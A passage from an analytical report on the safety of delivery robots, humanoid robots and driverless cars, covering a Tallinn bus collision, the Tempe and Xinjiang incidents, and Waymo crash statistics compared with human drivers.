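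These reasons call for different repairs. If the advertisement and the lined-up signals were enough to cause the mistake, other robots with working sensors could make it at other junctions. If the sensor was broken, the robot should have detected the fault and stayed on the pavement. In either case, the software could treat a doubtful signal as red. The customer would wait a minute or so longer each time, which is a short delay for a grocery delivery.

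Wilkins reports that Aaviksoo also said "exceptional situations do occur". Cruise's chief executive reportedly called his company's 2023 crash an "edge case". That description fits this incident even less well, because illuminated advertisements are common in cities and Tallinn is dark at 6 p.m. from late October until well into the new year.

In 2017, when Starship was preparing to send robots to the United States, it was still teaching them to handle signalled crossings in Tallinn. The Guardian (Nigeria)'s *Estonian robots headed for US must master crosswalks* describes a robot that crossed only when the pedestrian light was green. Starship kept its robots away from lights with push buttons, because they had no arm to press one, and was adding speakers and microphones to help them at crossings. Daily Baltic reports that a delivery robot in Tallinn ran into the right wheel of a turning bus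 in April 2020, but nobody was hurt.

Starship's explanation accounts for the signal error but not for why the robot entered the road with a bus approaching. A robot that checked the traffic as well as the light, as a careful pedestrian does, might have stopped at the kerb despite misreading the signal. Checking the traffic is hard for a robot, however. At 1.4 metres per second, a normal walking pace, it needs about seven seconds to cross a 10-metre road, and a bus travelling at 40 km/h covers nearly 80 metres in that time. The robot would therefore have to detect vehicles 80 metres away in the dark, from knee height, past parked cars and people's legs. If it cannot do that reliably, it depends almost entirely on the signal, and a single misreading can put it in front of a bus.

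A remote operator could supply the second check. 凤凰网 reports that Starship's website describes the robots as 99 percent autonomous, which leaves some room for human help. Investigators should find out whether anyone was watching this crossing, and whether the software detected any uncertainty in its reading of the signal that could have triggered a request for help.

The Machine Record reports that Starship rerouted its robots away from the junction during its investigation. Waymo took the same kind of measure after one of its cars entered floodwater. Such measures keep vehicles away from the one place where the company knows they can fail, but don't protect people at similar places nearby.

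### Did the robot leave the scene?

Wilkins quotes a Tallinn Transport official who told ERR, "The robot fled, if you can put it that way." The company said that leaving a crash without meeting the legal obligations of those involved might be an offence. Andrei Novikov, a member of its management board, said more cautiously that the robot had driven away after the collision and that the police would have to establish what had happened and why.

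Starship denied that the robot had fled. Aaviksoo said it had stayed for about 10 minutes and contacted the support team, which moved it off the road. The Machine Record gives a slightly different account, in which Starship's telemetry (data the robot sent to its operator) showed that the robot had moved to a safe spot beside the road and stayed there for several minutes.

Most of these statements can be true together, since the robot could have waited beside the road for 10 minutes and still left before the police arrived. Two accounts are harder to reconcile with that wait. Wilkins writes that the robot reportedly continued on its delivery route after the collision, and BRF's *Estland* briefly reports that the impact flung the robot across the road and that it then left. Both may omit the wait. The telemetry is probably the best evidence of where the robot was and when, but Starship holds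 it and has an interest in what it shows. The police can compare it with the bus company's video, at least for the first moments after the impact.

The argument over fleeing obscures how little a delivery robot can do after a crash. A human driver can look for injured people, call an ambulance and give their name to the police, but a robot can only stay or leave, so its remote staff must do the rest. They might see a dented bus through the robot's cameras but not the passengers who fell inside. Moving the robot out of traffic seems reasonable if nobody is lying next to it, but it would be unreasonable to send it away without asking the bus driver whether anyone was hurt. Starship could keep a robot near the scene of any collision with a vehicle until a member of staff has spoken to someone there.

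### A fall in Arizona

A parking attendant in Tempe, Arizona, has sued Starship over a collision in autumn 2023, when she was 73. The lawsuit alleges that a Starship robot crossed in front of her in a garage at Arizona State University, then reversed and knocked her down as she walked behind it. She says she suffered a spinal fracture, and her lawyers say the injuries have left her with a lifelong impairment, according to KYMA's *Arizona woman sues food delivery robot company for injuries* (2026). No court has ruled on these claims.

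A university police report supports part of her account. According to the report, the robot drove away moments after she fell, then reversed a second time. The officer recorded a cut on her arm but could not have seen a fractured vertebra, so the report neither confirms nor contradicts the later diagnosis. Starship gave the police the robot's video, which should be the best evidence of how the collision happened.

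The number of impacts is less certain than some headlines imply. Wilkins writes that the robot allegedly rammed the woman repeatedly as she tried to get up, and *Arizona Woman Sues Food Delivery Robot Company* (Cortright, 2026) also refers to repeated strikes. KYMA's summary of the police report mentions a second reversal but no second impact.

A slow robot can cause a serious injury because most of the energy comes from the victim's own fall. Suppose that a 40-kilogram robot moves at 1.4 metres per second. Its kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed:

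½ × 40 × 1.4² ≈ 39 joules

Now suppose that it knocks over a person who weighs 65 kilograms and is 1.6 metres tall. Her centre of mass drops by roughly half her height:

65 × 9.8 × 0.8 ≈ 510 joules

The fall releases about 13 times as much energy as the robot carried, and a robot that hits someone behind the legs can cause a fall without pushing hard. Limits on a robot's weight and speed therefore protect older people less than one would expect from the numbers. Reversing calls for particular care because people readily walk close behind a vehicle that has just passed them, expecting it to keep going, and a squat box on six wheels gives few clues that it is about to change direction. A warning sound and a short pause before it reverses would give them time to move.

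Josh Kolsrud, a lawyer who commented on the case for KYMA, said that Arizona law requires a person to monitor each delivery robot remotely and requires the company to carry at least $100,000 of insurance for it. If the robot reversed as suddenly as the lawsuit alleges, monitoring would have done little to help, because a remote worker would have had only a second or two to notice the woman behind the robot, understand where it was about to go and stop it. The insurance may also be too little, since treatment and compensation for a permanent spinal injury could easily exceed $100,000.

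Cortright reported in July 2026 that a cyclist in New Jersey planned to sue Uber and an autonomous vehicle company, alleging that a robot had struck him while he was riding. A plan to sue is weaker evidence than the police report and video in the Arizona case.

Disputes like these go back at least a decade. In July 2016 a K5 security robot, made by the American company Knightscope, knocked down a 16-month-old boy at a shopping centre in Palo Alto, California. The robot was about five feet tall and weighed about 300 pounds. The boy's parents said that it hit his head, ran over his foot and kept going. Knightscope apologised but said that the robot had swerved to avoid the boy, that he had run backwards into it, and that it had then stopped. As in Tempe, the company had the machine's data, while the injured person's side relied mainly on eyewitness accounts.

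### Blocked pavements

On 31 August 2026, a woman on a morning run in Chicago filmed a cluster of Coco delivery robots filling the pavement. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Delivery robots clog up Chicago sidewalk after 'deployment error'* (2026), the company said the robots were leaving their station to start the day's work when an error caused several of them to change route at the same time. Coco apologised for the inconvenience.

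The incident was minor, and the runner joked about it. The cause is more interesting than the harm because many machines had the same problem at once, as Waymo's cars did in the San Francisco power cut. People can usually get round one robot, but several together can block the pavement.

Wheelchair users need more space to pass a delivery robot than runners do. American accessibility standards generally require a clear path at least 36 inches wide. A Starship robot is about 22 inches wide, so if it stops at the edge of a five-foot pavement, it leaves about 38 inches, which is just enough. On a four-foot pavement it leaves about 26 inches, which is too narrow for most wheelchairs. Someone on foot can step off the kerb and walk round the robot, but a wheelchair user may have to wait for it to move, or go back to the last dropped kerb and travel in the road.

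The best-known case happened in Pittsburgh in October 2019. Emily Ackerman, a doctoral student who uses a wheelchair, was crossing a busy road near the university when she found a Starship robot standing on the dropped kerb she needed. In an article for CityLab, she described being stuck in the road as the traffic lights changed. The University of Pittsburgh suspended the robot trial. The robot was waiting to cross, and to a designer the dropped kerb was the obvious place to wait, because a small wheeled machine needs it too. Waiting a few feet to one side would make crossing slightly slower but leave the dropped kerb free.

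Six years later, a widely shared video from West Hollywood, California, showed a Serve Robotics delivery robot getting in the way of a man on a mobility scooter until the two collided. Two cases cannot establish how often this happens, but they suggest that testing a robot among people who can step aside will miss a serious problem for those who cannot.

### A kick in Xinjiang

Delivery robots mostly do harm by stopping in or rolling into the wrong place, while humanoid robots can hurt people with their limbs or by falling on them. Prada (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration*, describes a video of a show in the Xinjiang region of China. The robot, a G1 made by the Chinese company Unitree, was about the height of a child. It was performing a spinning kick while children watched from close by, and its foot hit a boy in the stomach. He doubled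 over and fell. Prada reports that he was not seriously hurt.

Prada's article is mostly comic and relies on a video posted to Reddit. According to its subheading, engineers called the robot's behaviour "as intended", but the article doesn't name any engineer who said this. The description could still be right, because a robot that correctly performs a programmed kick will kick anyone standing there.

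Engineers commonly prepare such a move in three steps:

1. They record a person doing the kick, or animate it, and convert the movement into a target angle for every joint at every instant.
2. They train a controller in simulation, by trial and error, to follow those targets without losing its balance.
3. During the show, the controller measures the robot's joint angles and the tilt of its body many times a second and adjusts the motors to stay on target.

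None of these steps measures the distance to a person, so the controller cannot detect a child in range until the foot makes contact. Even then, it detects only that the leg has fallen behind its target, and it may respond by driving the motors harder. The ability to recover from a shove or an uneven floor also makes these robots keep pushing when the obstacle is a person.

The video doesn't show whether this robot worked that way or whether an operator started the kick at a bad moment. In either case, nothing checked that the space was clear during the kick.

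The G1 has a depth camera and lidar in its head, so it probably had the equipment to detect someone that close. Using that equipment to stop a kick is harder, because the software has to spot a child while the head is spinning and then abandon the kick without falling over. The robot would need another practised movement for each point where it might have to stop.

Until robots can do that, spectators have to stand well back. If a child runs towards the robot at 2 metres per second and the operator takes 1.5 seconds to react, the child covers 3 metres in that time. If the robot needs another second to finish its movement, the child covers 2 metres more. Adding about 0.7 metres for the reach of the robot's leg gives a safe distance of nearly 6 metres. The children in Xinjiang were within a leg's length. A physical barrier is better than a line on the ground, because an excited five-year-old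 may run across a line.

### How hard can it kick?

Prada passes on two figures for the G1, a weight of roughly 70 pounds (32 kilograms) and joints that can produce more than 100 newton metres of torque, and admits to being unsure what they mean for a child's stomach. Torque is a turning force, so its effect depends on the length of the limb. Unitree gives the combined length of the G1's thigh and calf as 0.6 metres. If the hip produces 100 newton metres, the foot at the end of a straight leg can push with a steady force of:

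100 ÷ 0.6 ≈ 170 newtons

A kick is more violent than a steady push, because the leg is already moving when it arrives. The following figures are assumptions, since no measurements of this kick are public. If the leg strikes with an effective mass of 3 kilograms at 4 metres per second, it carries 24 joules of energy. If the child's abdomen and backward movement bring it to rest over 5 centimetres, the average force is:

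24 ÷ 0.05 = 480 newtons

The peak force would be higher than the average. If the foot stopped within 2 centimetres, as it might if it hit a rib, the average force would rise to 1,200 newtons.

A comparison in the press that equates a 100-newton kick with a 10-kilogram object means very little without a speed and a stopping distance. A 10-kilogram bag at rest weighs 98 newtons, and a parent can lay it on a child's lap without hurting them. If the same bag fell on the child from half a metre up, it would carry 49 joules and press with an average of about 1,000 newtons if it stopped within 5 centimetres.

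The figure of 100 newtons also seems too low for a full spinning kick by this robot. It is less than the steady push the hip could produce, and about a fifth of the estimate above. Someone may have confused newtons with newton metres. For comparison, an international specification for industrial robots, written for those working beside adults and not children, allows 110 newtons of steady force on the abdomen and twice that in a brief impact.

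### Why stopping a humanoid can make it fall

A humanoid robot needs power to stand, so cutting its power to stop it from hitting someone can make it fall. It balances by constantly adjusting the motors in its ankles, knees and hips, and the joints of many humanoids go slack without power.

Factory robot arms avoid this problem with brakes that lock the joints when the power fails. Because the arm is bolted to the floor, it stops without falling. Brakes would also freeze a humanoid's pose, but it would stay upright only if its centre of mass were above its feet and it were barely moving. If it lost power mid-kick, with one foot in the air, it would probably topple.

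The energy of such a fall is easy to estimate from the robot's published size. The G1 is 1.32 metres tall. If its mass is spread evenly along its height, its centre of mass drops by about 0.66 metres as it goes from standing to lying flat:

32 × 9.8 × 0.66 ≈ 207 joules

This is more than eight times the energy in the assumed kick. For a stiff body that tips over from the feet, the speed of the head as it reaches the ground is the square root of three times gravity times height:

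√(3 × 9.8 × 1.32) ≈ 6.2 metres per second

That is about 14 mph. A larger humanoid is worse on both counts. Unitree's H1 weighs about 47 kilograms and is about 1.8 metres tall, so its fall releases about 415 joules.

These are upper estimates for what a bystander would absorb. A robot with slack joints folds at the knees instead of tipping over stiffly, and much of the energy goes into the floor. But a small child next to a falling robot could still absorb a large share of it, and would have about a second to get out of the way. An operator who sees a child within reach of a kicking G1 therefore has a difficult choice, because cutting the power might stop the kick but bring the whole robot down on the child.

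A controlled stop is usually safer than cutting the power. The robot puts both feet down, lowers itself into a crouch and only then switches off its motors. Halving the height of its centre of mass halves the energy of any fall that follows. But a controlled stop takes a second or two and requires working software. If the software is at fault, cutting the power may be the only option. Operators therefore need both kinds of stop, the training to choose between them, and enough empty space around the robot that neither is likely to hurt anyone.

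### Accidents and allegations at work

Engineers usually work much closer to humanoids than audiences get. In a video that spread in July 2025, an H1 humanoid hanging from a frame began thrashing its arms and legs while the people around it tried to get clear. Cix Liv, whose company REK owned the robot, said his team had run a whole-body control program while its feet were off the ground. This explanation makes sense because a balancing program is designed for a floor that pushes back when the robot moves a leg. Without a floor, each correction falls short, so the program makes a bigger one. Checking for weight on the feet before starting the program would prevent this particular accident.

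The most serious claims about workplace danger come from a lawsuit. In November 2025 Robert Gruendel, former head of product safety at the American humanoid robot maker Figure AI, sued the company in federal court in California. He alleges that Figure dismissed him after he warned its leaders that its robots were strong enough to fracture a human skull. He also alleges that a malfunctioning robot cut a gash a quarter of an inch deep in a steel refrigerator door. Figure said it dismissed him for poor performance and called his allegations false.

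Gruendel was in a position to know about the company's safety tests, but he also has a financial interest in winning. The claim about strength is plausible because a robot built to lift and carry as much as an adult worker needs powerful arms, which can break bone when they move quickly. The court would have to decide whether Figure knew this and neglected it. Test results and the company's internal messages would be better evidence than either side's public statements.

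### Rates that nobody can calculate

Starship's robots have completed more than ten million deliveries, according to the company's website as reported by 凤凰网, but outsiders can't determine how often the robots hurt people because they don't know how many injuries never become public. If the Tallinn crash and the alleged collision in Tempe were the only two events in which the robots hurt anyone, the rate would be one per five million deliveries. If the public hears of only one such event in 50, the rate would be one per 100,000.

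The Tempe case gives some reason to suspect that many incidents never become public. Police wrote a report on the collision, which happened in autumn 2023 and allegedly broke a woman's spine, but it was in the news in July 2026 because she had sued. Someone with a minor injury would have much less reason to see a lawyer. The Machine Record, an attempt to collect such incidents, bases its listing of the Tallinn crash on press reports, with no document from a regulator or court.

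The number of deliveries is also a poor measure of exposure to risk, because a robot that crosses six city streets on one delivery has six chances to misread a signal, while one that crosses a university lawn has almost no risk of meeting a bus. To judge the danger that appeared in Tallinn, researchers would need to know how many signalled crossings the robots make, ideally split between day and night. To judge how much the robots obstruct pavements, they would need to know how long the robots stand still on narrow ones.

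Nobody adds up the hours that humanoid robots spend moving near the public, so there isn't even a rough total. A manufacturer may know how many robots it has sold, but the people who hire them for shows, shops and festivals know the hours. Without a total, videos of injuries can't show whether ten injuries happened in a thousand shows, which would be alarming, or in a million, which would make the robots safer than many fairground games.

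The known cases probably also overstate the share of harm that comes from kicks and understate the share that comes from obstruction, because kicks get more publicity. News of a robot kicking a child will spread online within a day, but there is usually no record when a wheelchair user turns back at a kerb blocked by a robot.

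## Do driverless cars crash less often than human drivers?

On ordinary streets, Waymo's driverless cars crash much less often than human drivers. Two analyses, one by the insurers' institute IIHS and one by Waymo, found that the cars' rate of injury crashes was about 80 percent lower than that of human drivers in the same cities. The data on deaths also favor Waymo's cars but are still too limited to be conclusive. Nobody can make the same comparison for Waymo's American rivals, because they do not publish enough mileage data to calculate crash rates. IIHS (2026) has asked NHTSA to close this gap.

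### Which crashes to count

Until mid-2025, robotaxi companies had to report scrapes that human drivers usually keep to themselves. For the IIHS study, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the federal reports and kept only the crashes that a person would probably have reported to the police:

1. They took 1,692 reports on Level 4 vehicles from July 2021 to December 2024 and removed the duplicates, which left 977 incidents.
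2. They dropped 239 incidents in which a person was driving, the vehicle was not on a public road or nothing had really crashed, as when a parking barrier came down on a car. Two more had too little description to judge.
3. They asked of each remaining incident whether a reasonable person would have reported it. The answer was yes for 80, maybe for 79 and no for 577. A deployed airbag always meant yes.
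4. They counted the maybes as yes. Of the resulting 159 crashes, 89 involved Waymo vehicles, and 64 of those vehicles were driverless.

Waymo's driverless cars covered 49.96 million miles in that time:

64 ÷ 49.96 ≈ 1.28 crashes per million miles

The human crash rate came from police records for the same urban areas, excluding freeways, where Waymo did not yet run driverless cars. Human drivers had about 900,000 crash involvements in 222 billion miles, or 4.06 per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68 percent lower, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 60 to 75 percent. Fourteen of Waymo's 64 crashes injured someone, a rate of 0.28 per million miles, which is 81 percent lower than the human rate of 1.49.

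| Area | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |

The two crashes in Austin are too few to support a conclusion. The human crash rate for San Francisco is probably an underestimate. More than half of the recorded human crashes there involved an injury, compared with 29 percent in Phoenix, which suggests that police around San Francisco seldom record crashes that only damage property. In notes to its own data, Waymo (2025) warned that police-reported rates in California are difficult to compare with those elsewhere. The human figure also covers Oakland and other surrounding areas, while Waymo's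 cars stayed mostly within the city. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate in San Francisco was about 75 percent lower than the human rate, though that figure is based on five crashes.

The overall figure is not misleading, even though Waymo drove a larger share of its miles in Phoenix than people did and a smaller share in Los Angeles. If people had driven Waymo's miles in each city at that city's human crash rate, they would have had about 192 crashes. Waymo had 64, which is 67 percent fewer.

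The judgement in the third step matters much more. Counting all 372 driverless Waymo crashes in the sample gives 7.4 per million miles, 83 percent above the human rate. Researchers who know that a car is driverless might dismiss a minor crash too readily. As a check, Teoh and colleagues looked for signs of police involvement in the crashes they had rejected, across all companies, and found them in 16 percent. Restoring 16 percent of the rejected Waymo crashes would add about 49 and raise Waymo's rate to 2.3 per million miles. That is still 44 percent below the human rate, so the researchers' judgement affects the size of the gap but almost certainly not its direction.

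### Waymo's own count

Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers, which by June 2026 covered 271.3 million driverless miles in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo focuses on crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag, which avoids having to judge which minor scrapes to count.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
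| Serious injury or death | about 58 | 3 | 95% fewer |
| Any injury | about 1,020 | about 180 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | 80 | 82% fewer |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% fewer |
| Cyclist injured | 65 | 9 | 86% fewer |
| Motorcyclist injured | 43 | 8 | 82% fewer |

Waymo calculates the figures in the human column from police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles on surface streets (all roads except freeways) in the counties where it operates. For the "any injury" figure, it adds an allowance for the 32 percent of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates go unreported. Finally, it divides each city into small areas and weights the human crash rate in each one by the miles Waymo's cars drive there, because dense districts have more crashes per mile than quiet suburbs.

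Waymo also counts the vehicles involved in crashes rather than the crashes themselves. Two human-driven cars that collide add two vehicles to the human total, and both cars' miles count toward human mileage. A collision between a robotaxi and a human-driven car adds only one vehicle to Waymo's total. Counting crashes for humans but vehicles for Waymo would nearly halve the human rate and make Waymo look worse than it is. The IIHS study also counts vehicles.

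These adjustments are reasonable, but they have large effects. After weighting and the allowance for unreported crashes, Waymo's human benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 1.27 in the IIHS study for the wider region. San Francisco accounts for more than half of the expected injury crashes but less than a third of Waymo's miles. Leaving it out reduces Waymo's overall advantage from 82 to about 73 percent. Keeping San Francisco but removing the allowance for unreported crashes in every city reduces the advantage to about 74 percent.

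Waymo's injury crash rate is still about 55 percent lower than the human rate under a much harsher comparison. Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles includes injuries that someone only alleged, while the human rate of 1.49 in the IIHS study omits all unreported injuries. The years and cities do not match exactly, but it is hard to find a plausible way of comparing the rates that eliminates Waymo's advantage.

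The IIHS study was less encouraging about cyclists. It found three crashes between driverless Waymo cars and bicycles, a rate 19 percent above that of human drivers, but the interval ranged from 62 percent lower to more than three times higher. Waymo's larger record suggests that the higher rate was due to chance.

### Who hit whom

When an automated vehicle and another road user collided, the other road user usually struck the automated vehicle. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) presents NHTSA's analysis of the same 1,493 crashes that Espeland used to study safety drivers. The automated vehicle was in front in 97 percent of the 446 rear-end crashes, and it was the vehicle struck in 94 percent of sideswipes between vehicles travelling the same way. It was stopped in about 60 percent of all crashes with the automated driving system engaged.

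When two human drivers have a rear-end crash, one strikes and the other is struck, so a randomly chosen driver has an even chance of being either. The automated vehicle was the one struck in 97 percent of its rear-end crashes, far more than half. Courts usually blame the driver behind, so the automated vehicle was probably not legally at fault in most of these crashes.

The 97 percent does not measure how well driverless cars avoid crashes. It could be that high because they rarely hit anyone or because they brake so erratically that other drivers keep running into them. Crash rates per mile can separate the two explanations, and Teoh and colleagues calculated them for Waymo. Its cars rear-ended other vehicles 91 percent less often than human drivers did. They were also rear-ended 40 percent less often than human drivers' cars, though the uncertainty range just includes no difference. Waymo's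 cars therefore seem no more likely than human drivers' cars to be hit from behind.

The 60 percent figure also includes many minor collisions. The IIHS researchers considered only 14 percent of crashes worth reporting to the police when the automated vehicle was stopped, compared with 43 percent when it was moving at 11 to 44 mph. The car was stopped in 28 of the 64 driverless Waymo crashes they kept in their analysis.

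Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) covers 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo car and caused an injury or deployed an airbag. In 48, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. A moving Waymo hit someone and might bear some responsibility in only one crash, the Santa Monica collision discussed below, though the review also shows that a stopped car can contribute to a crash. The review is based on Waymo's descriptions, but most of the crashes involved another driver who could dispute them.

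Most of Waymo's likely mistakes involved where its cars stopped and for how long. In October 2025, a routing error sent a car that was not cleared for freeways onto US 101, just south of the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right lane, where there was no shoulder. After more than two minutes, an SUV tried to get around it and hit a pickup truck, which broke through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

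Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes this crash because it happened on a freeway and nothing touched the Waymo. Police databases also omit vehicles that nothing touched, so that exclusion applies to human drivers too. But if driverless cars stop in strange places more often than people do, it favours driverless cars, because other people's collisions around a stranded robotaxi aren't counted against it.

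In November 2025, a teenager got out of a moving Waymo in Scottsdale, Arizona. The car braked hard, ran onto his foot and stayed there for more than eight minutes, until rescuers lifted the car. In 2023, a Cruise car drove on with a woman underneath it. A rule that a car should always move after a collision will eventually hurt someone, and so will a rule that it should always stay put.

### Deaths and the rule of three

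Fatal crashes are so rare that a fleet can travel a long way without one by luck. Suppose that a fleet's true rate is *r* fatal crashes per mile. The chance of having none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*), which falls to 5 percent when *rn* reaches about 3. A fleet with no fatal crashes in *n* miles can therefore rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any rate higher than:

3 ÷ *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND, an American research institute, used the same reasoning to estimate how far automated cars would have to drive to show that they were at least as safe as human drivers. Americans then had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, so automated cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need more than 12 years to cover that distance. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3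 million miles by June 2026, but at least one death had occurred during that driving.

The IIHS data provide a better human benchmark for Waymo because they count every vehicle involved in a fatal crash and leave out freeways. In those data, human drivers had 2.2 fatal involvements per 100 million miles. Waymo had none in the study's 50 million miles, but that distance is too short to show that its rate is lower than the human one. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 6 per 100 million miles, nearly three times the human rate.

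Three people have since died in crashes involving driverless Waymo cars. Westword, whose count runs to late August 2026, reports no finding of fault against Waymo in any of the crashes.

- In January 2025, a human driver in San Francisco ran into the back of an empty Waymo in standstill traffic. NBC Bay Area called it the first fatal crash involving a driverless car.
- In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe hit the rear left corner of a Waymo that was slowing to turn into a parking lot and waiting for a pedestrian to pass, according to Waymo's report as copied by Platform Aeronaut. The rider fell into the path of another car.
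- In August 2026, a vehicle in Dallas hit a man crossing outside a crosswalk and pushed him into a Waymo coming the other way, as described in FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*. Waymo said its car had detected him about 150 feet ahead and was already slowing from 24 mph, according to EVwire.

More recently, a crash in Phoenix involving two Waymo cars left one person with life-threatening injuries (Wong, 2026, *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3*). The police were still investigating at the time of the report.

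The crashes in San Francisco and Tempe fall within Waymo's 271.3 million miles. With two events instead of none, the 3 in the rule becomes about 6.3:

6.3 ÷ 271.3 million ≈ 2.3 per 100 million miles

That upper limit is just above the human rate of 2.2. People driving the same distance would have been involved in about six fatal crashes, and a fleet no safer than people would be involved in two or fewer about 6 percent of the time. This is decent evidence that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes than human drivers, but it falls slightly short of the usual standard for statistical significance, which is also why Waymo does not yet report deaths separately.

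Counting only deaths that somebody has blamed on Waymo's driving gives a total of zero and lowers the limit to 1.1 per 100 million. That limit is not comparable with the 2.2 figure, which includes human drivers who were not to blame.

The fatal crashes also raise a doubt about Waymo's best figure, its count of three crashes with serious injury or death. Two of the three are apparently these fatal crashes, whereas only about one in ten such crashes is fatal among human drivers. The high proportion may be chance, or some serious injuries may be missing from the count, because Waymo needs a police report to put a crash in this category and marks the case "unknown" when it cannot get one. The injury and airbag figures do not have this weakness.

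### How fair is the comparison?

Neither analysis fully accounts for differences in where and when Waymo's cars and human drivers travel. In the IIHS study, nearly half of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or lower, compared with 8 percent of human crashes. About a fifth of the human crashes were on roads with limits above 45 mph, where Waymo had none. Crashes on slower streets tend to cause milder injuries, which favors Waymo in the comparison. Differences in night driving favor the human drivers, since 41 percent of Waymo's crashes happened in the dark, compared with 27 percent of human ones. This suggests that Waymo's cars drive more at night, when crash rates are higher. Neither analysis covers freeways or snow, so neither supports a claim about Waymo's cars in those conditions.

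Many of Waymo's cars travel empty, so they have no occupants who could be hurt in a crash. Of the 64 cars in the IIHS comparison, 31 were empty. Somebody was injured, or possibly injured, in 15 of the 33 crashes with people aboard and 6 of the 31 without. If the empty cars had carried people and the same proportion of their crashes had caused injuries, the total number of such crashes would have been about 29, and Waymo's rate would still have been around two-thirds lower than the human rate. Airbag deployments, which happen whether or not anyone is aboard, support the same conclusion.

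Waymo also runs newer cars than most people do, but this explains only a little of its lower rate of injury claims. A study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, as summarised by Waymo, compared insurance claims over 25 million driverless miles with claims against human drivers. Waymo had 92 percent fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90 percent fewer than drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

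The human average includes drunk, exhausted and distracted drivers. That average is the right comparison for judging what happens when Waymo's cars replace typical driving, but it is less useful to a sober, careful person deciding whether to take a robotaxi home. To match Waymo's overall crash rate in the IIHS study, that person would have to crash 68 percent less often than average. Some drivers surely do, but their rate is unknown because nobody records how many miles careful people drive.

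Both analyses depend on Waymo for mileage and for most descriptions of crashes. Cruise's false report to federal investigators is a reason to take this dependence seriously. However, for Waymo's crash rate in the IIHS study to equal the human rate, Waymo would have to have driven only 16 million of the 50 million miles it reported. Hiding enough injury crashes to close the gap would also be difficult, because the other people involved can go to the police, a lawyer or a newspaper.

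Software changes complicate predictions of future safety more than assessments of past safety. Waymo's 271 million miles combine many software versions, and the average crash rate does not exactly describe any of them. Understanding AI estimated that the fleet was driving almost 15 million miles a month in late 2025. At that pace, a version used for two months would cover about 30 million miles. If it had no fatal crashes, the rule of three could rule out only rates above 10 per 100 million miles, which is more than four times the human rate. A bad update could therefore be much more dangerous than a human driver and be replaced before there were enough deaths to detect the problem. A general decline in safety would show up sooner in injury crashes, but a fault confined to rare situations might not show up there either.

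### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, at about 8.30 a.m., an empty Waymo hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video. Five vehicles were queuing at a stop sign. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between its front and a large SUV. The Waymo was coming the other way at 17 mph, in a school zone with a 25 mph limit. It braked, hit her near its front right headlight and stopped almost immediately. She had minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

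Waymo said its car had slowed to under 6 mph before it hit the child, according to Semafor's *Waymo strikes child in first reported human accident* (2026). The company also said that, in its model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph.

That claim is plausible, though limited in scope. If the car braked at 0.8 g, it took about 0.6 seconds and 10.6 feet to slow from 17 to 6 mph. A person who braked just over a quarter of a second later than the car would have had less than four feet left to brake and would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. Few human drivers react as fast as a computer when someone steps out from behind an SUV.

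The comparison assumes, though, that the human driver was also doing 17 mph. With steady braking, the square of the speed falls by the same amount over the same distance, whatever the starting speed:

17² − 6² = 253, and √253 ≈ 15.9 mph

A car going slower than about 16 mph that began braking at the same point would have stopped before reaching the girl. The limit had been 15 mph until about 40 feet before the crash site. Even a human driver who reacted a quarter of a second later than the Waymo, but had slowed to 12 mph because children were nearby, would have hit her at only about 2 mph. These calculations assume the girl was in the same place, although a slower car would have reached her at a different moment, but they show how much the result depends on the approach speed.

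Waymo's car reacted better than a person probably would have, but that doesn't show it drove better, because careful drivers prevent many collisions before they need to react. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened an investigation into whether the car showed appropriate caution given the young pedestrians, crossing guard and double-parked vehicles nearby. Many human drivers would have gone past at 25 mph and hurt the girl badly, while others would have crept past. A model of one attentive driver at a single speed that Waymo chose cannot represent both.

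### Few crashes, repeated violations

Waymo's low crash rate is compatible with its cars repeatedly passing school buses and entering closed lanes. Such violations are rare compared with the miles driven, and one causes a crash only if someone is in the way at that moment.

School districts in Austin and Atlanta documented 25 illegal passes of stopped school buses by Waymo vehicles. If each pass had injured a child, Waymo's total would have risen from about 182 injury crashes to 207, and its advantage over human drivers would have fallen only from 82 to 80 percent. Because those injuries would change the overall comparison so little, it cannot show that passing stopped school buses is acceptable.

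The average also combines people who face very different risks. Waymo's cars had 96 percent fewer vehicle-to-vehicle injury crashes at intersections than expected, which benefits almost everyone who uses the streets. A fault around school buses endangers a small number of children, and entering a closed lane endangers road workers. NHTSA can accept that Waymo's cars prevent many injuries overall and still require the company to fix those faults, since fixing them would not reduce the benefit at intersections.

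## Why do these systems still fail in open environments?

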